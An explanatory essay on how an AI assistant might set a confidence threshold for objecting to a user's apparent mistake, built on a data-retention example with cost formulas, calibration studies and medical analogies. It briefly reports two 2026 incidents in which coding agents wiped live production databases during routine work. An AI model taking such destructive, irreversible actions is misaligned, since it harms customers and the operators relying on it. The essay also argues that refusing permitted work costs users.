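# When an AI assistant should object: setting the threshold by what is at stake

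## The choice between objecting and staying silent

Users of AI assistants sometimes misremember a figure, work from an old plan, or give an instruction that will not do what they want. An assistant that detects a possible mistake can object or stay silent. An objection here means any message telling the user that their claim, plan or instruction appears mistaken, from a short question to a firm challenge. The assistant rarely knows for certain whether the user is mistaken, so either choice can turn out badly. How sure it should be before objecting depends on how much harm would come from staying silent about a real mistake and from objecting when the user is right.

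Suppose an employee at a small software company asks an assistant to schedule a job that deletes customer records older than 30 days. The company set the period at 90 days in an earlier planning document, which the assistant has read. The company may have shortened the period without updating the document, or the employee may have misremembered it. The assistant puts the chance that the employee is mistaken at 20%. It also does not know whether the job will run on a test copy of the database, which a developer can rebuild in minutes, or on the live one that customers depend on.

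### Four outcomes

The assistant either objects or does not, and the user either is mistaken or is not.

| | User mistaken (90 days was right) | User not mistaken (30 days is right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant objects** | Correct objection: the user spends a minute checking and, on acting, keeps the records | Needless objection: the user spends the same minute and gains nothing |
| **Assistant stays silent** | Missed error: the job deletes every record between 30 and 90 days old | The job runs as the user intended |

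Judging an objection takes the user's time and attention, whether or not the objection is right. After reading many pointless warnings, people also start to skip later ones.

A missed error can harm people who never spoke to the assistant. In the example, they are the customers whose records are lost and the colleagues who have to restore them. "Stakes" here means the loss that follows if the mistake goes uncorrected, which varies enormously between cases that look alike in the conversation. Two accidents from 2026 give an idea of the range. Both began with an AI agent's error rather than a user's, so they are evidence only about the size of the loss.

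In April, a coding agent was doing routine work in a staging environment (a separate area for testing) for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the live database. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes a 30-hour crisis for the startup and its customers. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the hosting company's interface let a single call erase both without confirmation. The July case was less severe. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that wiped all 22 tables of a live database by pointing a migration tool at it as if it were a disposable copy.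 The site was a personal project, and its owner faced an unplanned rebuild but could recover most of the contents from backups and other sources.

In a table like the one above, a correct objection should have a cost above zero, even though the assistant was right. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this kind of mistake in a published table of lending costs. The table had a cost of 0 for turning away a bad borrower and 1 for turning away a good one, although a bank that denies a loan has the same cash either way. Elkan's remedy is to measure every cell from one fixed baseline. If the baseline is the case where the assistant stays silent and nothing goes wrong, a correct objection takes a minute of the user's time, just as a needless one does. Unlike a missed error, a correct objection can prevent a loss, but only if the user acts on it.

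### Confidence, calibration, precision and recall

The assistant's confidence is the probability it assigns to the user being mistaken, which is 20% in the example. This number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often users are actually mistaken. Across all the cases in which the assistant's confidence is 20%, the user should be mistaken in about one in five.

A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Elkan describes this pattern in naive Bayesian classifiers, simple statistical models that treat each clue as independent of the others. Their probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, but they mostly rank cases correctly. An assistant with the same fault might put the deletion request at 2% and some plain slip at 99%. The order would be right, but the 2% would be too unreliable to weigh against the loss of a database. For such a model, Elkan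 advises finding by experiment which of its distorted scores corresponds to the probability that matters.

A well-calibrated assistant can still be uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to make a prediction, points out that more training data will not help where the inputs lack the feature that settles the answer. The deletion request looks like such a case. The user probably knows whether the company changed its retention period, and the assistant does not. A far more capable model reading the same two texts might also arrive at about 20%. Asking the user is the quickest way to get the missing fact, which accounts for much of an objection's value.

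Calibration describes the assistant's probabilities, while precision and recall describe how it acts on them over many cases. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors to which it objects. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant receives 100 requests like this one, so 20 of the users are mistaken. If it objects every time, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%, with 80 needless objections. If it never objects, its recall is zero. Users notice poor precision quickly because they have to read every objection, but poor recall is much harder to spot because someone has to look for mistakes that nobody mentioned at the time.

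### Why one fixed level does badly

The simplest policy would be for the assistant to object whenever its confidence that the user is mistaken reaches a fixed level, say 50%. Now suppose that half of the 100 requests concern test copies and half concern live databases, with ten mistaken users in each half. Suppose also that the assistant can tell which database it has been working with.

| Policy | Objections | Needless objections | Missed errors, live | Missed errors, test copy |
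|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at 50% confidence or more | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Object at 10% confidence or more | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Object only if the database is live | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

With a cut-off of 50% confidence, the assistant stays silent and ten companies delete live records they meant to keep. With a cut-off of 10%, it interrupts all 50 people working on test copies to save ten of them a few minutes of rebuilding. The assistant's confidence is 20% in all 100 cases, so with any single cut-off it objects in all of them or none. It can't treat the two groups differently unless the cut-off also depends on the stakes.

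The policy in the last row halves the interruptions, and the errors it misses do little harm. It still produces 40 needless objections for ten correct ones, but a minute of checking is minor compared with the loss of live customer data. Precision and recall do not reflect the improvement. Between the second row and the third, precision stays at 20% and recall falls from 100% to 50%, because both measures count a lost test table and a lost customer database as one error each. A developer who tuned an assistant on those two measures alone would choose the policy in the second row, which interrupts users twice as often.

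A fixed threshold can also make an assistant raise minor problems and stay silent about serious ones. The same assistant might be 60% sure that a user has misspelt a column heading in a private draft. With a threshold of 50%, it would point out the misspelling but not object to the deletion.

The objection threshold is the level of confidence above which objecting has a better expected result than staying silent. It falls as the stakes rise relative to the harm done by an interruption. In the original example, the assistant also doesn't know which database it is working with, so it should weigh both possibilities and what is at stake in each.

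### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning is older than software assistants. Radar researchers did much of the early work on signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. A plain count of mistakes combines the two. A sentry may report fainter sounds in wartime than in peacetime because a miss would do more harm, even though the sentry's hearing is no better. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied this way of thinking to people watching for light signals against a uniform background. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, a choice that researchers now call abstention. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*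 summarises the rule as declining when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong label, the system should classify the input once the probability of either class passes 0.8, and decline otherwise. The rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are right.

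Elkan's 2001 paper deals with errors that do unequal harm. When one error is worse than another, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standard learning methods aim for the fewest mistakes and so in effect use a cut-off of 50%. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the harm from a mistake varies between transactions, as it does between a test copy and a live database. Horvitz had already applied this kind of calculation to an office assistant, LookOut, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut scanned each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability and on how bad each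 kind of mistake would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. Horvitz's table has the same structure as the one above, with "the user wants this service" in place of "the user is mistaken". Horvitz also observed that the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and drops when the user is rushed, because going without help is then worse.

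The comparison between LookOut and the deletion request is imperfect. When LookOut wrongly stayed silent, a user who wanted the calendar could easily fix this by clicking an icon to call up the program. Someone who has typed 30 instead of 90 has no reason to ask for help, so the error usually stays hidden until the damage appears. Silence is therefore a riskier default for an assistant that checks people's work than it was for one that managed their appointments.

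### Objecting and refusing

LookOut's users could also say "no" or "go away", and the program would disappear. An objection leaves the user in the same position. The employee can reply that the company changed its policy in the spring, and the assistant then schedules the job at 30 days. A refusal is a different act with a different price. If the assistant refuses and the user was right, which by its own estimate happens four times in five, the company does not get its job at all, and it keeps customer data for longer than it meant to. That costs far more than a minute of checking. A confidence of 20% can be ample for an objection about a live database and nowhere near enough for a refusal. (Requests that an assistant should decline because they would harm others are a separate matter, since the user there need not be mistaken about anything.)

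Respect for the user's autonomy is another reason to leave the decision with them, independent of the consequences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says models should follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case, because human autonomy and intellectual freedom are valuable. The company revised those rules in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The employee's instruction does not address the 90 days in the older document, so the assistant can use its judgment and point out the mismatch without overriding anyone.

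Ordinary software offers a cruder version of the same arrangement. Supabase, a database provider, announced a new version of its command-line tool in November 2026. Firerun's *Supabase CLI Defaults to Local Now, So CI Jobs May Skip Production* (2026) reports that commands that change a hosted project now wait for confirmation, with "no" as the default answer. In automated jobs, where nobody can answer, the command fails unless its author had already added a flag. The prompt depends on where the command will run, not on any estimate of whether the user is mistaken. It therefore has the opposite weakness to a fixed confidence level, because a routine change to a hosted project triggers it as readily as a bizarre one.

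Leaving the user free to go ahead only helps if the assistant objects before the action is taken. In the July accident, the agent told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault, but by then the tables were already empty. If a scheduled deletion first runs at midnight, a question at the time of scheduling gives the employee the rest of the day to check the retention period, while a note in the log the next morning comes after the data is lost.

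## Deriving the threshold from the costs

The objection threshold depends on how good or bad each of the four outcomes is. Horvitz showed how to calculate such a threshold for LookOut, the scheduling assistant, and the same steps work for objections.

### Horvitz's derivation

Let p be the assistant's confidence that the user is mistaken, and let U be the utility of an outcome, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

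Objecting: p × U(object, user mistaken) + (1 − p) × U(object, user right)

Silence: p × U(silent, user mistaken) + (1 − p) × U(silent, user right)

Plotted against p, each expression is a straight line. The line for silence is higher at p = 0, where an objection could only waste the user's time, and the line for objecting is higher at p = 1, where a mistake is certain and silence would let it through. The threshold is the value of p at which the lines cross.

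Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p leaves only two quantities. The harm H is what an objection costs when the user is right: U(silent, user right) − U(object, user right). The benefit B is what it gains when the user is mistaken: U(object, user mistaken) − U(silent, user mistaken). The result is

threshold = H / (H + B)

Pauker and Kassirer published the same calculation for medical treatment in 1975. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats a set of utilities for colorectal cancer: 0 for leaving a healthy person alone, −1 for treating a healthy person, −11 for treating a patient and −100 for missing the disease. The harm of treating a healthy person is therefore 1 and the benefit of treating a patient is 89, so treatment is worthwhile once the probability of cancer passes 1 in 90, or 1.1%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo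 and colleagues, 2018) calls this threshold model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but says that clinicians have not widely adopted it because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on.

### The threshold in costs

An assistant's developer will find costs easier to estimate than utilities. As before, the baseline is the case where the assistant stays silent and nothing goes wrong. Let L be the stakes, V the checking cost, and F the extra cost of a needless objection, such as the time the user spends explaining why the plan is right and getting back to work. Assume for now that the user acts on every correct objection and never notices a mistake unaided.

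| | User mistaken | User right |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant objects** | −V | −(V + F) |
| **Assistant stays silent** | −L | 0 |

The harm is V + F and the benefit is L − V. Putting these into Horvitz's result gives

threshold = (V + F) / (L + F)

Equivalently, the assistant should object when pL − V − (1 − p)F is above zero. V is not multiplied by a probability because the user bears it whether or not the objection is right.

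OpenAI's code-review team arrived at a formula of this form. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that comments on proposed software changes. In the notation used here, the team wants comments that maximise P(correct) × L − V − P(incorrect) × F, where L is the cost saved, V is the cost of human verification and F is the cost of a false alarm.

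The stakes of the deletion request can be measured in minutes of the user's time, with V = 1 and F = 4. If the job runs on a test copy that takes ten minutes to rebuild, the threshold is 5/14, or 36%. If it runs on the live database and the loss is equivalent to 3,000 minutes (50 hours of recovery work and dealing with customers), the threshold is 5/3,004, or about 0.2%. At the assistant's confidence of 20%, an objection saves 596 minutes on average for the live database but loses 2.2 minutes for the test copy, so the assistant should object only if the job runs on the live database.

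For a mistake that would waste only half a minute, the formula gives 5/4.5, or 111%. No probability is that high, so the assistant should stay silent even when it is certain, because the user would spend a minute checking to save half a minute. Elkan gives the general rule that if one action is at least as bad as another whatever the truth is, there is never a need to choose it. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but stylistic comments, and give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

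The same algebra gives the number of needless objections an assistant can make before its objections waste more time than they save. Suppose 100 users are working on test copies, 20 of them are mistaken, and the assistant objects to all 20. Each of these objections saves nine minutes after subtracting the time spent checking, for a total of 180 minutes. A needless objection wastes five minutes, so the assistant breaks even if it also objects to 36 of the 80 users who are right. At that point 20 of its 56 objections are correct, a precision of 36%, which equals the threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) uses this approach for monitors that can stop a robot partway through a task. It divides the cost saved by stopping real failures early by the excess cost of a false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. The result is the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still better than never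 intervening.

Each objection has to meet the threshold, because precision above the threshold only shows that the objections are worthwhile taken together. An assistant could have a precision of 60% on test copies and still waste time with every objection it makes at 10% confidence.

### Whether the objection changes the outcome

Users ignore some correct objections, and they catch some of their own mistakes without help. Let h be the heeding rate and s the chance that the user would catch the mistake anyway. If the assistant stays silent about a real mistake, the expected loss is (1 − s)L. If it objects, a share h of users act on the objection and avoid the loss. The others are where they would have been without it, with an expected loss of (1 − s)L each. The objection therefore saves h(1 − s)L on average, and this replaces L in the formula:

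threshold = (V + F) / (h(1 − s)L + F)

With h = 0.5 and s = 0.4, an objection saves only 30% of the stakes on average, which is three minutes for the test copy and 900 minutes for the live database. The thresholds rise to 5/7 (71%) and 5/904 (0.6%), respectively.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents from a more general starting point. Whether to intervene depends on the expected result with the intervention minus the expected result without it, so even a calibrated risk of failure is not enough to decide. Two tasks with the same risk can differ greatly in how easily someone can recover from an error. In the paper's example, opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, unlike sending an email to the wrong recipient. In the formula above, s is close to 1 for a mistake that stops a program from running, because the user will see it within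 seconds, and much lower for the wrong retention period.

Multiplying h by (1 − s) is correct only if heeding an objection and catching one's own mistake are unrelated. They may well go together, since a careful user is likely to do both. In the extreme case, the 40% of users who would catch the mistake anyway are all among the 50% who heed objections, so the objection helps only the remaining 10%. The threshold then rises to 1.6% for the live database and 100% for the test copy. If the two behaviors do go together, a developer who measured h and s separately and multiplied h by (1 − s) would overestimate the value of objecting.

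### The effect on later objections

So far, F covers only the user's time in the current exchange. A needless objection can also make the user less willing to listen next time. Suppose it makes the user one percentage point less likely to act on each of the next 20 sound warnings, and acting on each one would save 100 minutes. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × 100 = 20 minutes, which raises F from 4 to 24 minutes.

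| What the threshold takes into account | Test copy | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of this exchange, with every correct objection heeded | 36% | 0.2% |
| Also the heeding rate and the user's own checking | 71% | 0.6% |
| Also the harm to later warnings | 93% | 2.7% |

The 20 minutes are five times the original value of F, even though the user's willingness to listen has dropped by only one point. At 20% confidence, the assistant should still object about the live database and stay silent about the test copy. The change affects weaker suspicions, so an assistant that is 1% sure of a mistake on the live database should object under the figures in the second row but stay silent under those in the third.

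A missed error can also damage trust if the user later learns that the assistant had the relevant document and stayed silent. If that damage also meant 20 minutes lost in later warnings, those minutes would be added to the savings in the denominator, because objecting avoids the loss. The threshold for the test copy would fall from 93% to 53%, but the threshold for the live database would fall only from 2.7% to 2.6%. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulates both kinds of damage in flood warnings. When false alarms lower public trust much more than missed floods do, the best warning threshold is higher. The difference grows as forecasts become more accurate, so a better forecaster gains more from taking trust into account.

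Treating the harm from each needless objection as fixed overlooks how the losses could add up. For cases right at the 2.7% threshold, about 36 of every 37 objections are needless even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated. If each one lowered the heeding rate by one percentage point, 36 of them would reduce it from 50% to 14%. An objection about the live database would then save 252 minutes instead of 900, and the threshold would rise to 9%. At 9% the assistant would object less often, and some of the trust might return. The developer therefore has to find a threshold that fits the heeding rate it produces. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built this dependence into the standard cost calculation for severe-weather warnings. In their version, the share of people who comply depends on the false-alarm rate, and therefore on the threshold, and forecasters can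 make their forecasts more valuable by taking this into account when they choose the threshold.

Stating the probability may not be enough to protect the assistant's reputation. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, no wolf appears, and the villagers decide that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. But even when a 5% estimate is correct, no wolf will appear 19 times out of 20.

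### Asking a question first

An assistant can also ask a question or mention the point briefly: "The planning document says 90 days. Has that changed?" Horvitz treats a question as a third line on the graph. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want the service, but it is usually worth less than acting when the user does. If the three lines cross in the right order, silence is best when the probability that the user wants the service is low, a question is best when it is in the middle, and action is best when it is high. LookOut therefore used two thresholds.

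To find them for objections, suppose that a question has a checking cost v and an extra cost f when it is needless, both lower than V and F. It also has its own heeding rate k, which is lower than h because a user can more easily brush off a mild question. The threshold between silence and a question has the same form as before:

(v + f) / (k(1 − s)L + f)

For the threshold between a question and a firm objection, compare those two directly. If the user is right, the firm objection costs an extra (V − v) + (F − f). If the user is mistaken, it saves an extra (h − k)(1 − s)L, less the additional checking time V − v. Dividing the harm by the harm plus the benefit gives

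((V − v) + (F − f)) / ((h − k)(1 − s)L + (F − f))

This example uses v = 0.5, f = 0.5 and k = 0.4, keeps the earlier values of V = 1, F = 4, h = 0.5 and s = 0.4, and leaves out the effect on later warnings.

| | Stay silent | Ask a question | Object firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Below 34% | 34% to 98% | Above 98% |
| Live database | Below 0.14% | 0.14% to 2.2% | Above 2.2% |

If the assistant could not ask a question, it would stay silent about the test copy until it was 71% sure that the user was wrong. A quick question is worth asking once it is 34% sure. For the live database, the assistant should object firmly even at 20%, when the user is probably right. Objecting firmly means making sure the user deals with the point, for instance by asking for an explicit yes before scheduling the job. The assistant should still say that the document may be out of date.

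The question is useful only if users answer it properly. If users corrected 5% of their mistakes after a question about the live database, the first threshold would rise to 1.1% and the second would fall to 0.5%. The middle range, where asking is best, would disappear, and the assistant would do better to choose only between silence and a firm objection.

Medicine has a close parallel. Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for cases where one more diagnostic test is available, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The doctor rules out the disease if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats it if the probability is above the upper one, and orders the test if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy. A user's answer is also an imperfect test, because a user who misremembers the retention period may confidently confirm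 the wrong one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) places questions to users within the theory of the value of information, in which an agent accepts some loss to reduce its uncertainty before acting. It lists several recent systems built on this idea, including PRISM, which learns a cost-sensitive gate.

LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of costs. For example, someone who tells an assistant to object at 10% confidence, with V = 1 and F = 4, is acting as if a typical objection to a real mistake saved 46 minutes. If 46 minutes seems far too high or too low for their work, the threshold is wrong for them.

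### When the assistant's confidence is wrong

All these calculations assume that p is accurate, which is risky because current models' estimates can be too high or too low. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving open problems in geometric analysis. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, and it solved 10%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% on a chart-reading quiz and got 84% right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, although two scored better than the human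 tester.

These studies asked models about their own answers. An assistant's confidence that a user is mistaken could be better or worse, so a developer would have to measure it separately. Even then, a stated probability may partly reflect what the model is inclined to do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later abstain better than it predicted whether they were correct. If objections follow the same pattern, a stated confidence of 80% might mean little more than that the model is about to object.

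An assistant that is overconfident in its own judgement gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. For example, users might be mistaken 60% of the time when it says 95%, and 3% of the time when it says 0.1%. If we again leave out later warnings, the threshold is 71% for the test copy and 0.6% for the live database. On the test copy, the assistant objects when it says 95%, although the true figure of 60% is below the threshold, and each such objection loses 0.8 minutes on average. On the live database, it stays silent when it says 0.1%, although the true figure of 3% is well above the threshold, and each silence loses about 22 minutes on average. Overconfidence therefore causes needless objections where the threshold is high and missed errors where it is low, and the missed errors lose far more time.

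Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, describes this pattern for clinical prediction models, where overestimated risks are most likely to do harm at high thresholds and underestimated risks at low ones. Hoessly also gives two checks that also apply to objections. A system is better than one that never objects if, among the cases where it objects, the share of mistaken users is above the threshold. It is better than one that always objects if, among the cases where it stays silent, that share is below the threshold. The assistant in the example fails the first check on test copies, where the share is 60% and the threshold is 71%, and the second on live databases, where the share is 3% and the threshold is 0.6%.

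The second check is much harder to carry out, for the same reason that poor recall is hard to spot: at a rate of 0.6%, only about six in every thousand conversations where the assistant raised nothing contain a mistake. Passing both checks also doesn't show that the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a badly calibrated model can beat both of these simple policies and still do substantially better after someone corrects its probabilities.

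If the assistant ranks cases well, the developer can still apply Elkan's remedy and find the score that corresponds to the right probability. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model's estimates were useful for ranking even though they were poor as probabilities. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved three of the eight problems (38%) it rated between 80% and 89%, and 18% of those it rated between 70% and 79%. If an assistant's confidence in users' mistakes were distorted in the same way, a true threshold of 36% would correspond to a stated confidence somewhere in the eighties, though eight problems are too few to give a precise number. The study also included only problems the model rated at 50% or more, so it gives no guidance for thresholds near 1%.

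Another option is to move the threshold itself. Rothblum and Yona assume that the probabilities may be off by up to α in either direction, and look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall compared with the best threshold in hindsight. When α limits the error at every stated probability, a threshold t below α/2 drops to zero, and one between α/2 and α becomes 2t − α. Thresholds from α to 1 − α stay where they are, and those above 1 − α move up in the same way as the low ones move down.

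With α at five percentage points, the 71% threshold for the test copy doesn't change, but the 0.6% threshold for the live database falls to zero, so the assistant would query every deletion there. This is partly reasonable, because an assistant whose probabilities may be off by five points can't tell a 0.6% risk from a 5% one. But the calculation treats F as fixed, and users learn to ignore an assistant that queries everything. Rothblum and Yona found this version of the rule overcautious when they tested it on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. A version based on the average calibration error did better, and assuming too large an error lost much of the benefit.

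### When stakes and confidence are linked

The formula multiplies p by L, where L is the loss when the user is mistaken. Using the average loss over all cases may therefore give the wrong result. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be working with the live database or a test copy, and doesn't know which. Users may take more care with live data, so that 10% are mistaken there and 30% are mistaken on test copies. The overall rate is still 20%, and multiplying it by the average stakes of 1,505 minutes gives an expected loss of 301 minutes. The correct figure is 151.5 minutes, because most of the mistakes happen on test copies, where they do little harm.

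A related error is to count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this happens in medicine when the event that defines the disease is also the outcome treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The risk of another clot then enters the calculation once as the probability of disease and again as part of the harm. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of the outcome must be to justify treatment. An assistant could make the same mistake by lowering p because nobody may need the deleted records, and lowering L for the same reason. L should include the chance that the loss occurs, and p should be only the probability that the user is mistaken.

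High stakes can also distort the estimate of p. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, then asked again in a fresh context that gave the same evidence but added the costs of each decision. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, their probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. If an assistant's confidence rises from 0.3% to 20% only because the database is live, the stakes count twice, once in p and once in the threshold, and the assistant will object when the evidence doesn't justify it. Fine-tuning reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. A developer could also have the assistant estimate p from the evidence alone, before it considers the consequences.

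### Putting the costs on one scale

The formula needs all its costs in the same unit. Yamin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university deciding whether to offer a struggling student extra support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the threshold is 9.1%. Another version gives only the time the support takes, about 45 minutes, and keeps the loss from a dropout at 1,000. The threshold can't be calculated in that version without knowing how much 45 minutes are worth.

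*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses an explicit exchange rate, the amount of task reward a user would give up to save one unit of attention. An agent's score is its reward minus that rate times the attention it has used. A question counts as using more attention if it is hard to read or if its answer is unlikely to be useful. The agent also has a fixed budget of questions, which limits interruptions even if the exchange rate is wrong.

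Converting harms into minutes cannot settle how much each person's time should count. The user spends the time checking, while customers and colleagues bear much of the loss from a deleted database. Counting everyone's minutes equally is a moral choice, and so is any other weighting. In the simplest version of the example, doubling the weight on harm to users who are right raises the threshold from 36% to 53% for the test copy and from 0.17% to 0.33% for the live database. At a confidence of 20%, the assistant would still object for the live database and not for the test copy.

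The estimate of the stakes can often be rough for the same reason. Solving the formula for L instead of p gives the lowest stakes at which an objection is worthwhile at a given confidence. At 20% confidence, this is 21 minutes in the simplest version. It rises to about 340 minutes, or most of a working day, when the formula includes the heeding rate, the user's own checking and the harm to later warnings. The assistant only needs to know whether losing the records would take longer than that to put right, not whether it would take 3,000 minutes or 30,000.

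## Judging the stakes without knowing the user's circumstances

In the original example, the assistant doesn't know which database the deletion job will run on. Ten minutes are at stake if it is a test copy and 3,000 if it is the live one. In most conversations users leave at least as much unsaid, so an assistant usually has to guess at the user's situation before it can set a threshold. Suppose 5% of the people who send this request are working with a live database. (Anthropic similarly recommends that its models imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message.) The assistant is still 20% confident that the user is mistaken, whichever database it is.

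### Weighing both possibilities

The expected stakes are 0.05 × 3,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 159.5 minutes. With the earlier values of V = 1 and F = 4, the threshold is 5/163.5, or about 3%, so the assistant should object. If it considered only the most likely case, the test copy, the threshold would be 36% and it would stay silent.

Of 100 users who send the request, 20 are mistaken, and on average one of those 20 is working with live data. Objecting to all 100 saves that one user 3,000 minutes and the other 19 a total of 190 minutes, while checking and explaining take 420 minutes. The net saving is 2,770 minutes, and nearly all of it comes from the user with live data.

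The 5% figure is a guess, but it doesn't need to be accurate. At 20% confidence, objecting is worthwhile if the chance of a live database is above 0.37%, or about one in 270. The decision is therefore the same whether the true figure is 2% or 20%.

That wide margin depends on the simple calculation. Including the heeding rate, the user's own checking and the harm to later warnings raises the threshold for an unknown database to 35%, so the assistant should not object firmly at 20% confidence. That would change if the chance of a live database were about 11%, so the guess at that chance now matters. A brief question may be a better choice than a firm objection. Using the earlier figures for a question's burden and heeding rate, and leaving out any effect on later warnings, a question is the best option when confidence is between about 3% and 31%.

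An assistant with no idea how common live databases are could instead pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the average number of minutes by which an option falls short of the best choice for someone who knew which database it was. At 20% confidence, with the simple costs, the regrets are as follows.

| | Live database | Test copy | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
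| **Stay silent** | 595.8 | 0 | 595.8 |

Objecting has by far the smaller worst regret, so this rule gives the same answer as the expected stakes. The two rules can disagree, though, because with two choices and two possible databases, minimising the worst regret amounts to treating the databases as equally likely, which lowers the threshold to 0.33%. An assistant that saw a 1% chance of a mistake would object under the regret rule but stay silent under the expected-stakes rule. The regret rule also depends heavily on which possibilities the table includes. Adding a third column for a hospital's patient records would lower the threshold again, even if such requests almost never involve them.

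### Finding out which database it is

The assistant could first ask, "Is this the live database?" The answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does next. The assistant would object without an answer, and it would still object if the user said the database was live. If the user says it is a test copy, which happens 95% of the time, the assistant stays silent and avoids an objection that would have wasted 2.2 minutes on average. Knowing the answer saves an average of 0.95 × 2.2, or about 2.1 minutes, so the question is worth asking only if it takes less of the user's time than that. A half-minute question would save a net 1.6 minutes on average.

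The answer is worth more when the assistant would otherwise have stayed silent. Under the fuller estimates, it is worth about eight minutes because it lets the assistant object in the 5% of cases where the stakes are high. If the assistant can read the connection settings, doing so is better still because it takes none of the user's time.

The assistant can also make its objection conditional: "If this is the live database, check the retention period first, because the planning document says 90 days." If people working on test copies need 15 seconds to read this and move on, the message saves an average of 29.6 minutes, compared with 29.3 for asking the half-minute question first and 27.7 for objecting outright. This works only if users know which database they are connected to.

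Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a related rule for voice agents, which may mishear a command or act on one meant for somebody else. Let G be the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the effort of answering a question. The agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right is at least

1 − κ / (G + C)

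C is larger when the action is harder to undo. If κ is half a minute, the agent needs to be 95% sure to act without asking when G + C is ten minutes, and 99.98% sure when G + C is 3,000 minutes. These levels are strict because the formula assumes that asking always settles the matter. Latif and colleagues point out that real users mishear questions and answer vaguely.

### Other clues to the stakes

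An operator, the company that builds a product on a model, often has more information about the stakes than the model has. The operator can describe those stakes in the model's instructions, or set a different threshold for each kind of work, as software teams do when they configure an AI reviewer for each code repository. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage in Nigerian primary care, shows how much such settings can differ within one field. It scores the same recommendations under three sets of penalties. For a health system with plenty of capacity for referrals, it deducts 50 points for missing an emergency. For one whose hospitals are nearly full, it deducts 8 points for sending a mild case for emergency care and gives only a moderate penalty for missing an emergency.

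The threshold an operator sets reflects its typical case and its own interests. A company whose staff nearly always work on test copies might reasonably choose a high threshold, but it would still apply when somebody connects to the live database. Every unnecessary referral strains a full hospital, but a missed emergency harms the patient most.

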